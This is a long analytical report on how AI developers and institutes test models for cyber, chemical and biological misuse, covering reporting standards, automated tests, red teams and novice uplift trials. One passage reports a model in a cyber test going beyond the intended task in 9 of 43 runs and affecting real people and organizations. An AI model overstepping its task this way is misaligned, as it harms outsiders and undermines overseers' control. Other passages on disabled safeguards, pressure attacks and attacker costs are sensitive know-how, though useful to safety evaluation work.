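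Another reason is that people often learn to get more out of a model after its release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, cites research finding that a single technique, such as giving a model tools or a scaffold, could raise its scores enough to rival those of significantly larger models. Zhang also cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, which found that models succeeded at more cyber tasks with larger computing budgets. Earlier tests with small budgets had underestimated what attackers could do.

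OpenAI accepts that its tests can miss such improvements. It regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what might emerge in real use. This is consistent with its aim of testing the high end, because a test can approximate the most that attackers could get from a model today and still fall well short of what they could get next year.

The third reason is that a single capable attacker may be enough to cause severe harm. OpenAI designed its framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If one successful attack could cause that much harm, the most capable attacker may matter more than the average one, although many weak attackers can also pose a serious risk together.

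Together these reasons make a good case for strong elicitation, at least when a company wants to show that a model is *not* dangerous. They also suggest that OpenAI didn't simply forget that attackers might differ from its own staff. OpenAI stated and explained its assumption, whereas mirror-imaging in the strict sense involves assuming that others are like oneself without acknowledging the assumption.

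Testers could still assume at a later stage that attackers use models the way developers do. To find the high end of what attackers are likely to do, testers need some idea of the whole range, and OpenAI's framework gives little detail about it. It describes a novice with a basic technical background but doesn't specify their skill with AI. Without evidence about how attackers use models, testers will probably build the best scaffolds they can think of, which are the ones developers know how to build.

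### When an upper bound misleads

A test can easily fall short of a true upper bound, which makes a low score falsely reassuring. For example, a company usually tests its own model alone, but an attacker may use several. McCaslin and colleagues note that people may perform better with several models because they can use one to check another's output. Testing a model without its safeguards can also understate what it can do. In two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, a model with safeguards scored higher than the version without them, perhaps because the training that removed refusals also made the model less capable.

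High scores can also hide differences in how much models help novices. Suppose two models each succeed on 90 percent of tasks when engineers run them as agents, but when novices use them through a chat window, the first succeeds on 5 percent and the second on 60 percent. Both would get the same score on an upper-bound test, but the second is much more dangerous to offer to the general public. If the company restricts both, it keeps the first, a useful model, from people who could do little harm with it, including network defenders. If it releases both because high scores have become routine, it takes a much larger risk with the second than it realizes. Sherman Kent similarly worried that readers would stop listening to worst-case estimates after too many false alarms.

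This problem grows as models improve. Zhang quotes a February 2026 report in which Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic also warned that it might soon be difficult or impossible to clearly rule out the next level of capability. At that point, the company learns little from another high score and needs to know which attackers gain from the model and by how much.

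The choice of safeguards also depends on the attacker's skill. A model that refuses dangerous requests may stop a novice who doesn't know how to get around the refusal. To stop more skilled attackers, a company may need to monitor use or restrict the model to people it trusts. OpenAI includes both among its possible safeguards. A test on a version that almost never refuses can't show how many attackers refusals would stop.

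An upper bound on attackers' success at one task also doesn't limit their success at another. OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds focus on well-defended targets and previously unknown flaws. These suit a developer's workflow, because an agent can try many attacks and a program can check whether each one worked. A low-resource attacker might instead look for a company that hasn't updated its software, or try to trick an employee. If an expert's agent succeeds against a well-defended network 1 percent of the time, a novice will probably do no better against that network, but might still succeed 20 percent of the time against a neglected one.

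OpenAI has a reason to concentrate on harder targets, since its framework is about severe harm, and it says its other safety measures also cover less serious risks. Leaving out an easier crime therefore isn't necessarily mirror-imaging. But it would be a mistake to take a low score on the hard tasks as evidence that the model offers little help to criminals in general, and a more serious mistake if a method that looked too crude to test turned out to cause severe harm.

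Biological tests can miss routes for more practical reasons. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a laboratory task can often be done in more than one way, but researchers may only be able to provide equipment for one. A study may also focus on one step to learn more about it, but then it reveals less about how people would manage the whole process. In both cases, the testers make a choice that real attackers would make for themselves.

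### What STREAM asks testers to disclose

Outsiders can judge these choices only if testers report them. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to develop STREAM, a reporting standard with 28 criteria. A company can earn full, partial or no credit for each. The first version covers automated tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It grades only the quality of the reporting, so a company could get a perfect score for clearly describing a bad test.

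To earn even partial credit on the first criterion, a company must state what type of attacker it is worried about. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a good answer, in which the attacker is a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. This is more specific than most of the frameworks in Zhang's survey, but like them, it omits how well the attacker can use AI.

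The standard is much more thorough about the testers' own use of the model. Testers should report which version they tested, which safeguards were on and how hard they tried to get around them. They should also describe their prompts, tools, scaffolds and any extra training, along with the number of attempts and the computing limits. In the example answer for this part, six researchers work full-time for eight weeks to get the best performance out of the model. Their 48 weeks of expert labor, not counting any outside help, are meant to represent a group with $15,000.

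The example is fictional, and a company could defend the mismatch as a deliberate upper bound. But it shows how two reasonable demands can conflict. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to be able to judge whether testers got the best performance out of the model and whether their methods match the skill of realistic attackers. If the attacker has few resources, working harder to get the best performance can make the testers' methods less realistic.

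Companies can handle this well by reporting several results. Under the standard, they should disclose whether they repeated a test under substantially different conditions and, if so, what happened. In another invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model scores 47.3 percent with the standard setup and 63.7 percent with more scaffolding, a larger computing limit and the best of five attempts. If a company also reported a result from an ordinary chat window, readers could see how much of the danger depended on developer-style use.

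The standard also calls for companies to forecast how much better the model might perform three to six months later, or one to two years later if people can download it. Readers can compare this forecast with what happens, which makes it easier to check than a general warning that attackers will improve.

McCaslin and colleagues give provisional advice on human participants in an appendix on uplift trials, separate from their graded criteria. Some of their interviewees said that practical constraints might lead organizations to use their own staff in a trial. McCaslin and colleagues warn that AI company employees "may have more technical sophistication than many relevant threat actors." Participants with security clearances may likewise know much more about the subject than most attackers. They advise researchers to report how they recruited participants, how much experience the participants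 had with AI, and what training and tools the participants received.

Most interviewees thought that participants should have some training or experience with AI if a trial is meant to measure the most a model can do. This is sensible for an upper bound, but it makes the participants more like developers and the result less informative about someone who has never learned to use the model well.

Many interviewees also said that participants often used AI less than researchers had expected. Some people may not realize, for example, that they can upload a photograph of an experiment and ask what went wrong. This is limited evidence that researchers overestimate how fully other people will use a model. It comes from interviewees' general impressions, and volunteers in a trial may have less reason to persist than an attacker who has months to learn.

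## Automated tests and expert red teams

Volunteers in a trial can use a model badly in ways the researchers did not expect. An automated test has no volunteers, so the testers make every decision about how to use the model, and the test reflects their working habits. Expert red teams involve people, but only specialists the testers have chosen.

### A break-in with no human attacker

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes one of the hardest current tests of computer intrusion, Zero Energy. In it, a model tries to break into a simulated company network without human help. Hacking exercises usually contain a deliberately planted flaw that guarantees a way in. AISI planted none in this network, whose design had gone through a security review.

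Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest model succeeded in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the older GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

A model can't run commands by itself, so someone has to write a scaffold, the software that runs them. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes this software in detail for an earlier Google DeepMind test. The researchers gave a model 50 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which it had to find a hidden piece of data in a computer system. They used two scaffolds, their own and one from Pattern Labs, the company that supplied the challenges. They gave the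 model a goal, a description of the environment and instructions for using a command line. The scaffold then ran each command the model wrote and sent back the output, up to 30 times.

A low-resource attacker using a chat window would have to pick a goal, describe a network they barely understand, copy each command and paste back the result by hand. They could get through 30 commands in an evening, whereas a professional attacker might run thousands. Google DeepMind's test combined expert scaffolds, which a low-resource attacker would lack, with a budget too small for a deliberate upper bound, so it fits neither case.

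Testers also decide which tools the agent gets. When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 on a capture-the-flag challenge, it deliberately gave the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended test and affected real people and organizations. AISI no longer turns on internet access by default, which makes its tests safer but removes a tool that nearly every real attacker has.

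AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards in both tests. This is normal practice, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes, but it can change the results a great deal. Mythos 5 scored far ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.8 on skills such as turning a software flaw into a working attack. Anthropic found that the public version, Fable 5, performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because its filters detect this kind of work and pass it to the older model. AISI warns that its Zero Energy results don't reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on.

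Finally, testers need a definition of success that a program can check. In Google DeepMind's test, a run succeeded if the flag appeared anywhere in the model's commands, their output or the model's replies, even if the model didn't recognize it. A thief who gets into a company's network has a harder job, because he has to work out which files are worth stealing.

### How many attempts count

Testers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it, they run a task n times and count the successes, c. They then work out how often a random selection of k runs would include at least one success:

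pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 10 runs, so its pass@1 is 20 percent. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 56 of them contain only failures. Its pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 78 percent. A reader who sees only one of these figures might think the model is weak or dangerous, depending on which one it is.

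The average over many tasks can also hide why a model fails. One model might solve half of the tasks every time and never solve the rest, so its average stays at 50 percent however many attempts it gets. Another might have a 50 percent chance of solving each task on any attempt, so its average rises from 50 percent with one attempt to 97 percent with five. An attacker with plenty of time would get much more out of the second model, although both have the same pass@1.

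Attempts also cost less in a test than in a real attack. A tester can reset a simulated network after each failure, but a failed attack on a real company may alert its defenders or get the attacker's AI account banned. (A criminal who can simply move on to another company is in a position more like the tester's.)

For GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the choice of k hardly matters. Twelve successes are a small sample, and a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would produce them about one time in twenty. Even so, an attacker with one attempt would do nearly as well as a tester with hundreds, provided both had the same model and scaffold. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer."

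### Starting from recorded attacks

Testers who start with what attackers have done should be less likely to assume that attackers would act as the testers themselves would. Rodriguez and colleagues did this by analyzing more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, drawing on Google's records of how known hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini models. They also used a public list of major incidents and detailed breach investigations by Mandiant, Google's security firm.

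From these they chose seven attack patterns that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The patterns include phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, and exploiting flaws that a software maker doesn't know about.

They then looked for bottlenecks, which they defined as stages that need at least a tenth of an attack's total resources. Ten security experts at Google studied 13 notorious attacks, such as the WannaCry ransomware of 2017, and estimated what it would take to repeat each stage. On average, preparing the malicious software or files took 36 percent of the resources, and gathering information about the target took 19 percent. The 50 challenges were meant to test the skills that the bottlenecks require.

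The model they tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of the 50:

| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Very simple | 2 | 2 |
| Easy | 8 | 4 |
| Medium | 28 | 4 |
| Hard | 12 | 1 |

The model did best on challenges about avoiding detection, where it succeeded 40 percent of the time, and worst on exploiting flaws, at 6 percent. It often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations on a plan that didn't work. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and that this model couldn't give them breakthrough abilities.

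Less than two years later, GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy make that conclusion look dated, although the two tests differ too much to compare directly. The method still has supporters, including Zhang, who cites it to argue that companies should link tests of a model's capabilities more closely to the study of attackers.

Even this method partly reflected the testers' own environment. The experts estimated what each stage would cost "a hypothetical median-skilled cyber expert at Google" working without AI, and the researchers valued that person's time at $500,000 a year. They chose this standard openly, to make the estimates for different attacks comparable, so it isn't mirror-imaging in the strict sense.

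But the choice affects which stages look difficult. Suppose a stage takes a Google expert one day out of a hundred. It is well below the threshold for a bottleneck, yet a novice might be unable to do it at all, and a model that did it for him would make an enormous difference. A survey about Google experts can't reveal bottlenecks of this kind. (The researchers also asked for the minimum a sophisticated attacker would need, which is even further from the novice.)

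The tests also differed from the records in how the model was used. Most of the recorded uses the researchers list are requests for help with one part of a job. Hacking groups used Gemini to ask about publicly known flaws, get help with scripts, study the staff of target organizations and make fraudulent emails more persuasive. The records influenced which skills the researchers tested, but in the tests the model worked alone at a command line, the way a developer would use it.

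This can make a model look less useful to attackers than it is. If Gemini wrote a good command with one wrong character, an experienced hacker could fix it in seconds, while the agent in the test might fail the challenge. A model's low score when working alone is therefore not an upper limit on what a skilled person could do with its help.

The records also come from groups that Google was already tracking, which are usually persistent and well organized, and often backed by a state. The records are better evidence about those groups than about amateurs acting alone.

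The tests left out some parts of a crime. The researchers gave the model its goal and target, so it didn't have to choose a victim. Phishing was one of their seven patterns, but no challenge included a person who might fall for a fraudulent email. The last stage covered finding data and getting it out of the network, but not negotiating a ransom, collecting the payment or hiding the money. A thief can break in successfully and still fail at any of these. He can also make money through fraud without breaking in, and a model that helped him do so might score poorly on all 50 challenges.

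### Questions about laboratory work

Automated biology tests are often much simpler. In the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, testers compare the model's answers about laboratory problems with virologists' answers. Claude Mythos Preview got 57 percent right, and the models Anthropic compared it with scored as low as 40 percent, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's system card.

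Anyone could paste one of these questions into a chat window, so this setup is closer than a custom scaffold to what a low-resource attacker would use. But an expert wrote the question. A novice would have to reach the problem, notice that something was wrong and know which details to mention. If he just asked "why didn't it work?", he might get a much worse answer from the same model.

He would also have to act on the reply without an answer key. If he faced five such problems and the model had a 57 percent chance of being right about each, it would have about a 6 percent chance of getting all five right. He might do better if some mistakes quickly became obvious, or if his problems were more basic than the ones that interest virologists. The score doesn't measure how often either would happen.

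As with cyber tests, the version of the model matters, and Anthropic took several of its biology scores for Mythos 5.1 from a version without safeguards. But an attacker may not need a company's private version. According to Zhang, OpenAI found in August 2025 that gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of laboratory know-how and troubleshooting.

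Testers can show how much safeguards contribute by testing several versions of a model. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organization SecureBio compares one version without biological safeguards, one with only some of them, and several with all of them. It found mixed changes in ability since earlier models and no sudden jump.

More importantly, SecureBio found that an early version of the model without its outer filters rarely refused a set of dangerous requests. It told OpenAI, which then supplied an updated version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so a low-resource attacker using the public model would probably not have noticed the problem.

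*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines its attacker unusually clearly, as someone who has general scientific knowledge but no expertise in the field, has no laboratory, and can send a commercial model unlimited messages. It tests 12 commercial models with prompts based on experts' questions and with an automated agent that increasingly pressures a model to comply. Few novices could do this alone. Jin and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and treat the result as a cautious estimate for a novice who has ready-made red-team materials.

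In the study, models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted pressure. The AI judge that scored the answers rated the harmfulness of their content about 18 points higher on a 100-point scale than three human experts did, so the study uses the judge only to rank models. A company that took such a score as an absolute measure of danger could badly overestimate what an attacker would get.

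The newest biology tests resemble novice use even less than earlier ones did. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several. In Bio-Probe, a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In EUREKA-Bench, it invents new computational methods for biology. These tests are useful for assessing a research assistant, but a low-resource attacker is unlikely to be testing hypotheses.

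Companies are making this shift because they increasingly assume that their models cross the lower thresholds. Anthropic finds it hard to be sure whether Mythos 5.1 crosses its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it assumes that the model does and applies the matching safeguards. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists threshold tests only for the Critical level. Assuming that a model crosses the lower thresholds is cautious, but it means that new tests add little to what we know about weaker attackers.

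### What expert red teams add

Red teamers can follow up on an interesting answer, which a fixed set of questions doesn't allow. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked panels of experts and non-experts, from inside and outside the company, to probe the model on every stage of developing a biological or chemical weapon. The panels scored how much the model helped and whether the resulting plans were feasible. Anthropic mainly wanted to know whether the model could replace scarce specialists.

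In a related exercise with a beneficial goal, Anthropic paired five PhD biologists with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to develop new ways to resist engineered pathogens. Each biologist therefore worked with someone who could use the model the way a developer would.

Anthropic's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns a well-resourced team that lacks only a world-class specialist. The exercise imitates such a team fairly well, though it would be a strange way to imitate a lone attacker. Anthropic therefore seems to have chosen this design deliberately, rather than assuming that attackers use models the way developers do.

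Anthropic ran a larger exercise for the newer Mythos 5.2, with results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It had two scenarios, each with 16 participants. One was about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements. Twenty-seven of the 32 participants thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

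If a working day is eight hours, the graders' estimate implies that the model made the teams about 7.5 times as fast. But no similar teams did the work without the model, so the participants and graders had to imagine how that would have gone. People who have just spent two days with a capable assistant may misjudge how they would have managed alone.

The results also depend on who takes part. The best overall report on Mythos 5.2 came from a team of experts on the viruses in question. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's chemical red team had two members, both experienced in defending against chemical weapons. They found the model useful but saw no new insights from it. Other chemists might have asked better questions or rated the same answers more highly.

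It would help to know how much of this variation comes from how experts rate answers and how much from how they question the model. The three experts who scored transcripts for Jin and colleagues agreed closely, but they were rating the same answers. Experts who would give an answer the same score might still get quite different answers from the model. A company could check this by giving the same model and task to two separate panels.

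Red teams matter more as automated tests become too easy. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an earlier review, Mowshowitz complains that decisions about Anthropic's higher thresholds now rest largely on "vibe checks" because models keep getting top scores on the formal tests. He agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 is below the higher biology threshold, but he isn't convinced that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability.

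Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 tends to make mistakes that "require significant expertise to catch." Experts can catch and correct these mistakes as they go, so their high rating could overstate how much the model would help a novice, unless the panel also recorded how often it had to correct the model.

### What a score can show about a weaker attacker

The table compares four of these designs on the six points used earlier.

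| Point of comparison | Zero Energy | Google DeepMind's challenges | Virology Capabilities Test | Anthropic's biology exercise for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | Nobody; the model works alone | Nobody, but a Google expert sets the standard for costs | Nobody, but virologists write the questions | Biologists with doctorates and AI specialists |
| Access to models | Cyber safeguards off | An experimental Gemini model | Varies; testers often remove safeguards | Mythos 5.1, before its release |
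| Skill and setup | An autonomous agent | An agent in two professional scaffolds | A clear, complete question | An expert in language models helps each biologist |
| Time and resources | 12 runs for the newest model | 30 commands per challenge | One answer to each question | 16 hours |
| Task and goal | Break into a well-secured network | Reach a stated goal on a given system | Solve a problem someone has already noticed | Design new defenses against pathogens |
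| Measure of success | A completed attack | A hidden piece of data | The virologists' answers | Experts' judgment |

On most points, all four resemble a developer's use of a model more than a low-resource attacker's, and in all of them someone other than the attacker defines the task. Zero Energy least resembles ordinary chat use, but it may be the most worrying for anyone concerned about unskilled attackers. If a model can carry out a whole attack by itself, the person who starts it needs much less skill. The man at the chat window could do as well as the engineer if he had the same model, a ready-made agent and a target.

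Money might not stop him either. The public model Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At those prices, an attack that required an agent to read 50 million tokens and write 5 million would cost $600, which many people could afford. His main obstacle would be the safeguards, which AISI had switched off.

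The Virology Capabilities Test gives limited evidence about what a novice attacker could do with a model. A high score shows that the model knows a lot about laboratory problems, but the novice still has to do the laboratory work, describe what went wrong and decide whether to trust the answer. An expert red team can say more about whether a plan is feasible, but its members already have the judgment that a novice lacks.

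A low score on a test like Zero Energy would be reassuring about an attacker who uses the model through a chat window, but only for the kind of break-in the test covers. The attacker might still use the model to write a convincing fake invoice.

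## Controlled trials with human participants

In an uplift trial, the participants decide how to use the model, but the researchers choose the participants, models, time limit and task. A trial can therefore contain assumptions about the attacker too.

The first prominent trials, in 2024, tested only what people could write down. OpenAI studied 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, some of whom had a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, too little to rule out chance. RAND, an American research institute, had 36 experts, students and novices plan biological attacks, and found little difference between the plans made with and without a model. RAND's participants used public models that sometimes refused to help, so safeguards may partly explain the result. Models have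 improved so much since then that both studies are now mainly of historical interest.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, brought 153 novices into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which was then the largest of its kind. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions. No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

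Everyone first took a four-hour course on using AI models, which covered prompting, uploading images and documents, and dealing with made-up answers. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use both models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could switch freely between the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

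Both groups could read online forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask another person for help. The laboratory had all the necessary equipment. The participants received goals without instructions and had to work out which methods to use and which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

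The five tasks resembled stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
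| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

In the bottom row, four people with models succeeded and five without. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large handicap to a large benefit.

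The researchers had expected far more people to finish, planning for success rates of 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. A separate group of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 27 and 12 percent. With the low rates that occurred, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is still informative about very large effects, because if models had enabled 40 percent of novices to finish, about 31 people in the model group would have done so.

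Models seem to have helped most with growing cells, where the gap of 14 percentage points narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was significant, with 80 percent of those who had models succeeding against 63 percent of those who didn't. This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests and used a one-sided test that looked only for a benefit.

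Because so few people had completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimate that AI models would multiply the success rate on a typical new task of this kind by about 1.4. Given the statistical model's assumptions, there is a 95 percent probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 percent credible interval). If 20 percent of novices could do such a task unaided, the best guess is that 28 percent could do it with AI models, but the figure could plausibly be as low as 15 percent or as high as 52. There is about a one-in-seven chance that AI models wouldn't help at all.

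The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead at 21 of them. In DNA assembly, fewer people in the model group finished the task, but the group was ahead at every step before the last. These 21 leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a group that starts a task more often will tend to stay ahead for a while. In a further analysis that accounted for the order of the steps, the estimated probability that models helped people get further was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

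Partial progress could matter a great deal to an attacker who has more time or later finds someone able to finish the job, but it matters less to one who stays stuck.

The completion rates also suggest that success was concentrated in a few people. If success at each task were independent of success at the others, multiplying the three core rates would give an expected completion rate of about 2 percent for the model group and 1 percent for the internet group. The actual rates were several times higher. Part of the reason is that people had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus, but some participants were probably also much better at laboratory work. An average over 77 people may therefore be a poor estimate of what an unusually able novice could do, and that novice could be the one to worry about.

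### How the novices used the models

People in the model group wrote an average of 23 prompts a day, so most of them did use the tool. But their use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks, and four in ten never uploaded an image.

When the researchers asked what had helped, both groups named YouTube most often, ahead of any single AI model. This makes sense because the work depends on seeing how someone holds an instrument or what healthy cells look like. Over the course of the study, participants with models became less convinced that the models helped them, while those without became more convinced that they were at a disadvantage.

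The transcripts suggest that participants could get usable step-by-step instructions from the models for growing cells, but that the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but they weren't much quicker to request the right ones.

Hong and colleagues consider two explanations for the gap between these results and the models' high scores on biology tests. The tests may exaggerate how useful a model is to a novice, because experts write the questions and a novice wouldn't know what to ask. Or the models may have been capable of giving more help than the participants knew how to get. If the second explanation is right, someone who used the models the way a developer does might have done much better.

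The trial offers some evidence against the second explanation. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, and neither were those who uploaded more images. Prior experience with AI models didn't noticeably increase the benefit either. However, the researchers could examine these patterns only for growing cells, where more than half of the internet group succeeded anyway. Heavy use can also mean that someone is stuck. People with four hours of training or some chatbot experience are also much less skilled than engineers who build scaffolds for a living.

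### Who the novices resembled

The participants resembled a low-resource attacker in some ways. They had little laboratory experience and no expert to guide them, and they used the models through a browser, without specialized software built around them.

In other ways they were students taking an unusual summer job. About 81 percent were undergraduates, and half of all the participants came from biological fields. Those who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, well above the norm of 100. Their course in prompting also gave them a better start than many people get. They earned an hourly wage whether or not their experiments worked, so they may have been less determined than someone with a cause or a grudge. (They did turn up, though, for an average of 37 of the 39 sessions.)

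The participants' working conditions differed from both an attacker's and a developer's. They worked in a laboratory that somebody else had set up, equipped and stocked with materials, but they couldn't ask a friend, post a question online or read about the tasks at home in the evening. Few attackers would work in such a good laboratory with so little contact with other people.

These conditions affected completion and uplift differently. The supplied laboratory presumably raised completion in both groups, since nobody failed for lack of equipment. The ban on outside help probably lowered completion, but it may have raised uplift, because someone who can ask a knowledgeable friend needs a model less. Training could only have increased uplift, because everyone took the course but only the group with model access could use what it taught. The missing safeguards also could only have increased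 uplift.

A different time limit could have widened or narrowed the gap between the groups. Half of the model group had succeeded at growing cells after about 31 days, compared with 45 days for the internet group, so a five-week study might have found a bigger gap than the eight-week one did. With several more months, the internet group might have caught up, or more people in the model group might have finished the harder tasks.

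The models in the trial are now about a year and a half old, and GPT-5, the most important addition during the study, was added only on day 28. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, notes that companies released four new frontier models during the trial. A team of four had spent more than a year and $1.9 million on it. He suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the quicker automated tests are still a good guide.

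He also thinks the trial may understate how much models can help people outside a study. Users may need longer to learn how to work with a model, and other companies may build tools that make the model easier to use. Even so, the results surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk.

### Novices at a computer

A second trial from the same period found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems that required only a computer. The problems came from eight sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and had time limits from 90 minutes to 13 hours.

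Ten participants, most with backgrounds such as English, film or psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, each worked either with or without models on longer problems that involved writing code. The model group had a tool that connected them to several leading models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

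Overall, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or about 3.5 times. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure compares odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), not success rates. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the average score rose from 5 to 28 percent.

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. But the comparison favored the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on most of the written sets.

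Models didn't help on one long virology problem, where people without them scored 58 percent and people with them scored 53 percent. The researchers gave all participants the scientific paper they needed, which probably removed much of the work a model could have done. A model may be most useful to a novice who hasn't found the right source yet.

The models usually did better alone than with a novice. On a set of molecular biology questions, for example, they scored 49 percent by themselves, while people using them scored 25 percent. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and some probably replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Even when people using models were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45 percent of the time. A low-resource attacker who had the same trouble judging answers could also reject a correct one.

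This trial left the models' safeguards on, as they would be for most members of the public. About 90 percent of the people with models appeared to have no difficulty with the safeguards, but the researchers inferred this from written comments that did not mention any. These people were also answering test questions, and someone who openly asked for help with a weapon might have a very different experience.

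The ten people who answered the written questions resembled low-resource attackers most in knowing little biology. Most of them were paid staff working in person, and some participants in each group had experience in testing models or writing prompts. In that respect they were closer to developers than the students in the laboratory trial were. The other 47 also knew little biology, but they could program, which made them more like developers too. Neither group had to choose a goal, obtain materials or carry out an experiment.

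### Why the two biology trials differ

Both trials mainly used models from mid-2025, so newer models can't explain the difference. Safeguards can't explain it either, because the laboratory trial found the smaller effect even with safety filters removed.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of measure. In the laboratory, 55 percent of people without models succeeded at growing cells, so the ratio of success rates could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everybody with a model had succeeded. The ratio in the computer trial was 3.5. Odds don't have this ceiling, and comparing them leaves a smaller gap. Models multiplied the odds of success at growing cells by about 1.8, compared with 4.16 in the computer trial.

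The type of task probably matters more. A novice can finish a written question by copying the model's correct answer, but in a laboratory the novice still has to find the right materials, use unfamiliar equipment and notice when something has gone wrong.

Participants in the laboratory trial also had to define the problems for themselves, which is closer to an attacker's position than being given clearly defined computer tasks. On the other hand, some steps in a real attack take place on a computer, and the laboratory trial could miss a large benefit from using a model at one of those steps if participants then failed at the next.

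The participants also differed, since some in the computer trial had tested models before. Neither trial can show how much this mattered. Giving the same laboratory tasks to experienced AI users with no biology training would help to separate the effect of skill with models from the effect of task difficulty.

### A pilot at Los Alamos

A smaller laboratory study shows how much occasional human help can matter. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten used the internet, and five also used OpenAI's o1 model. The participants had about three days to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein.

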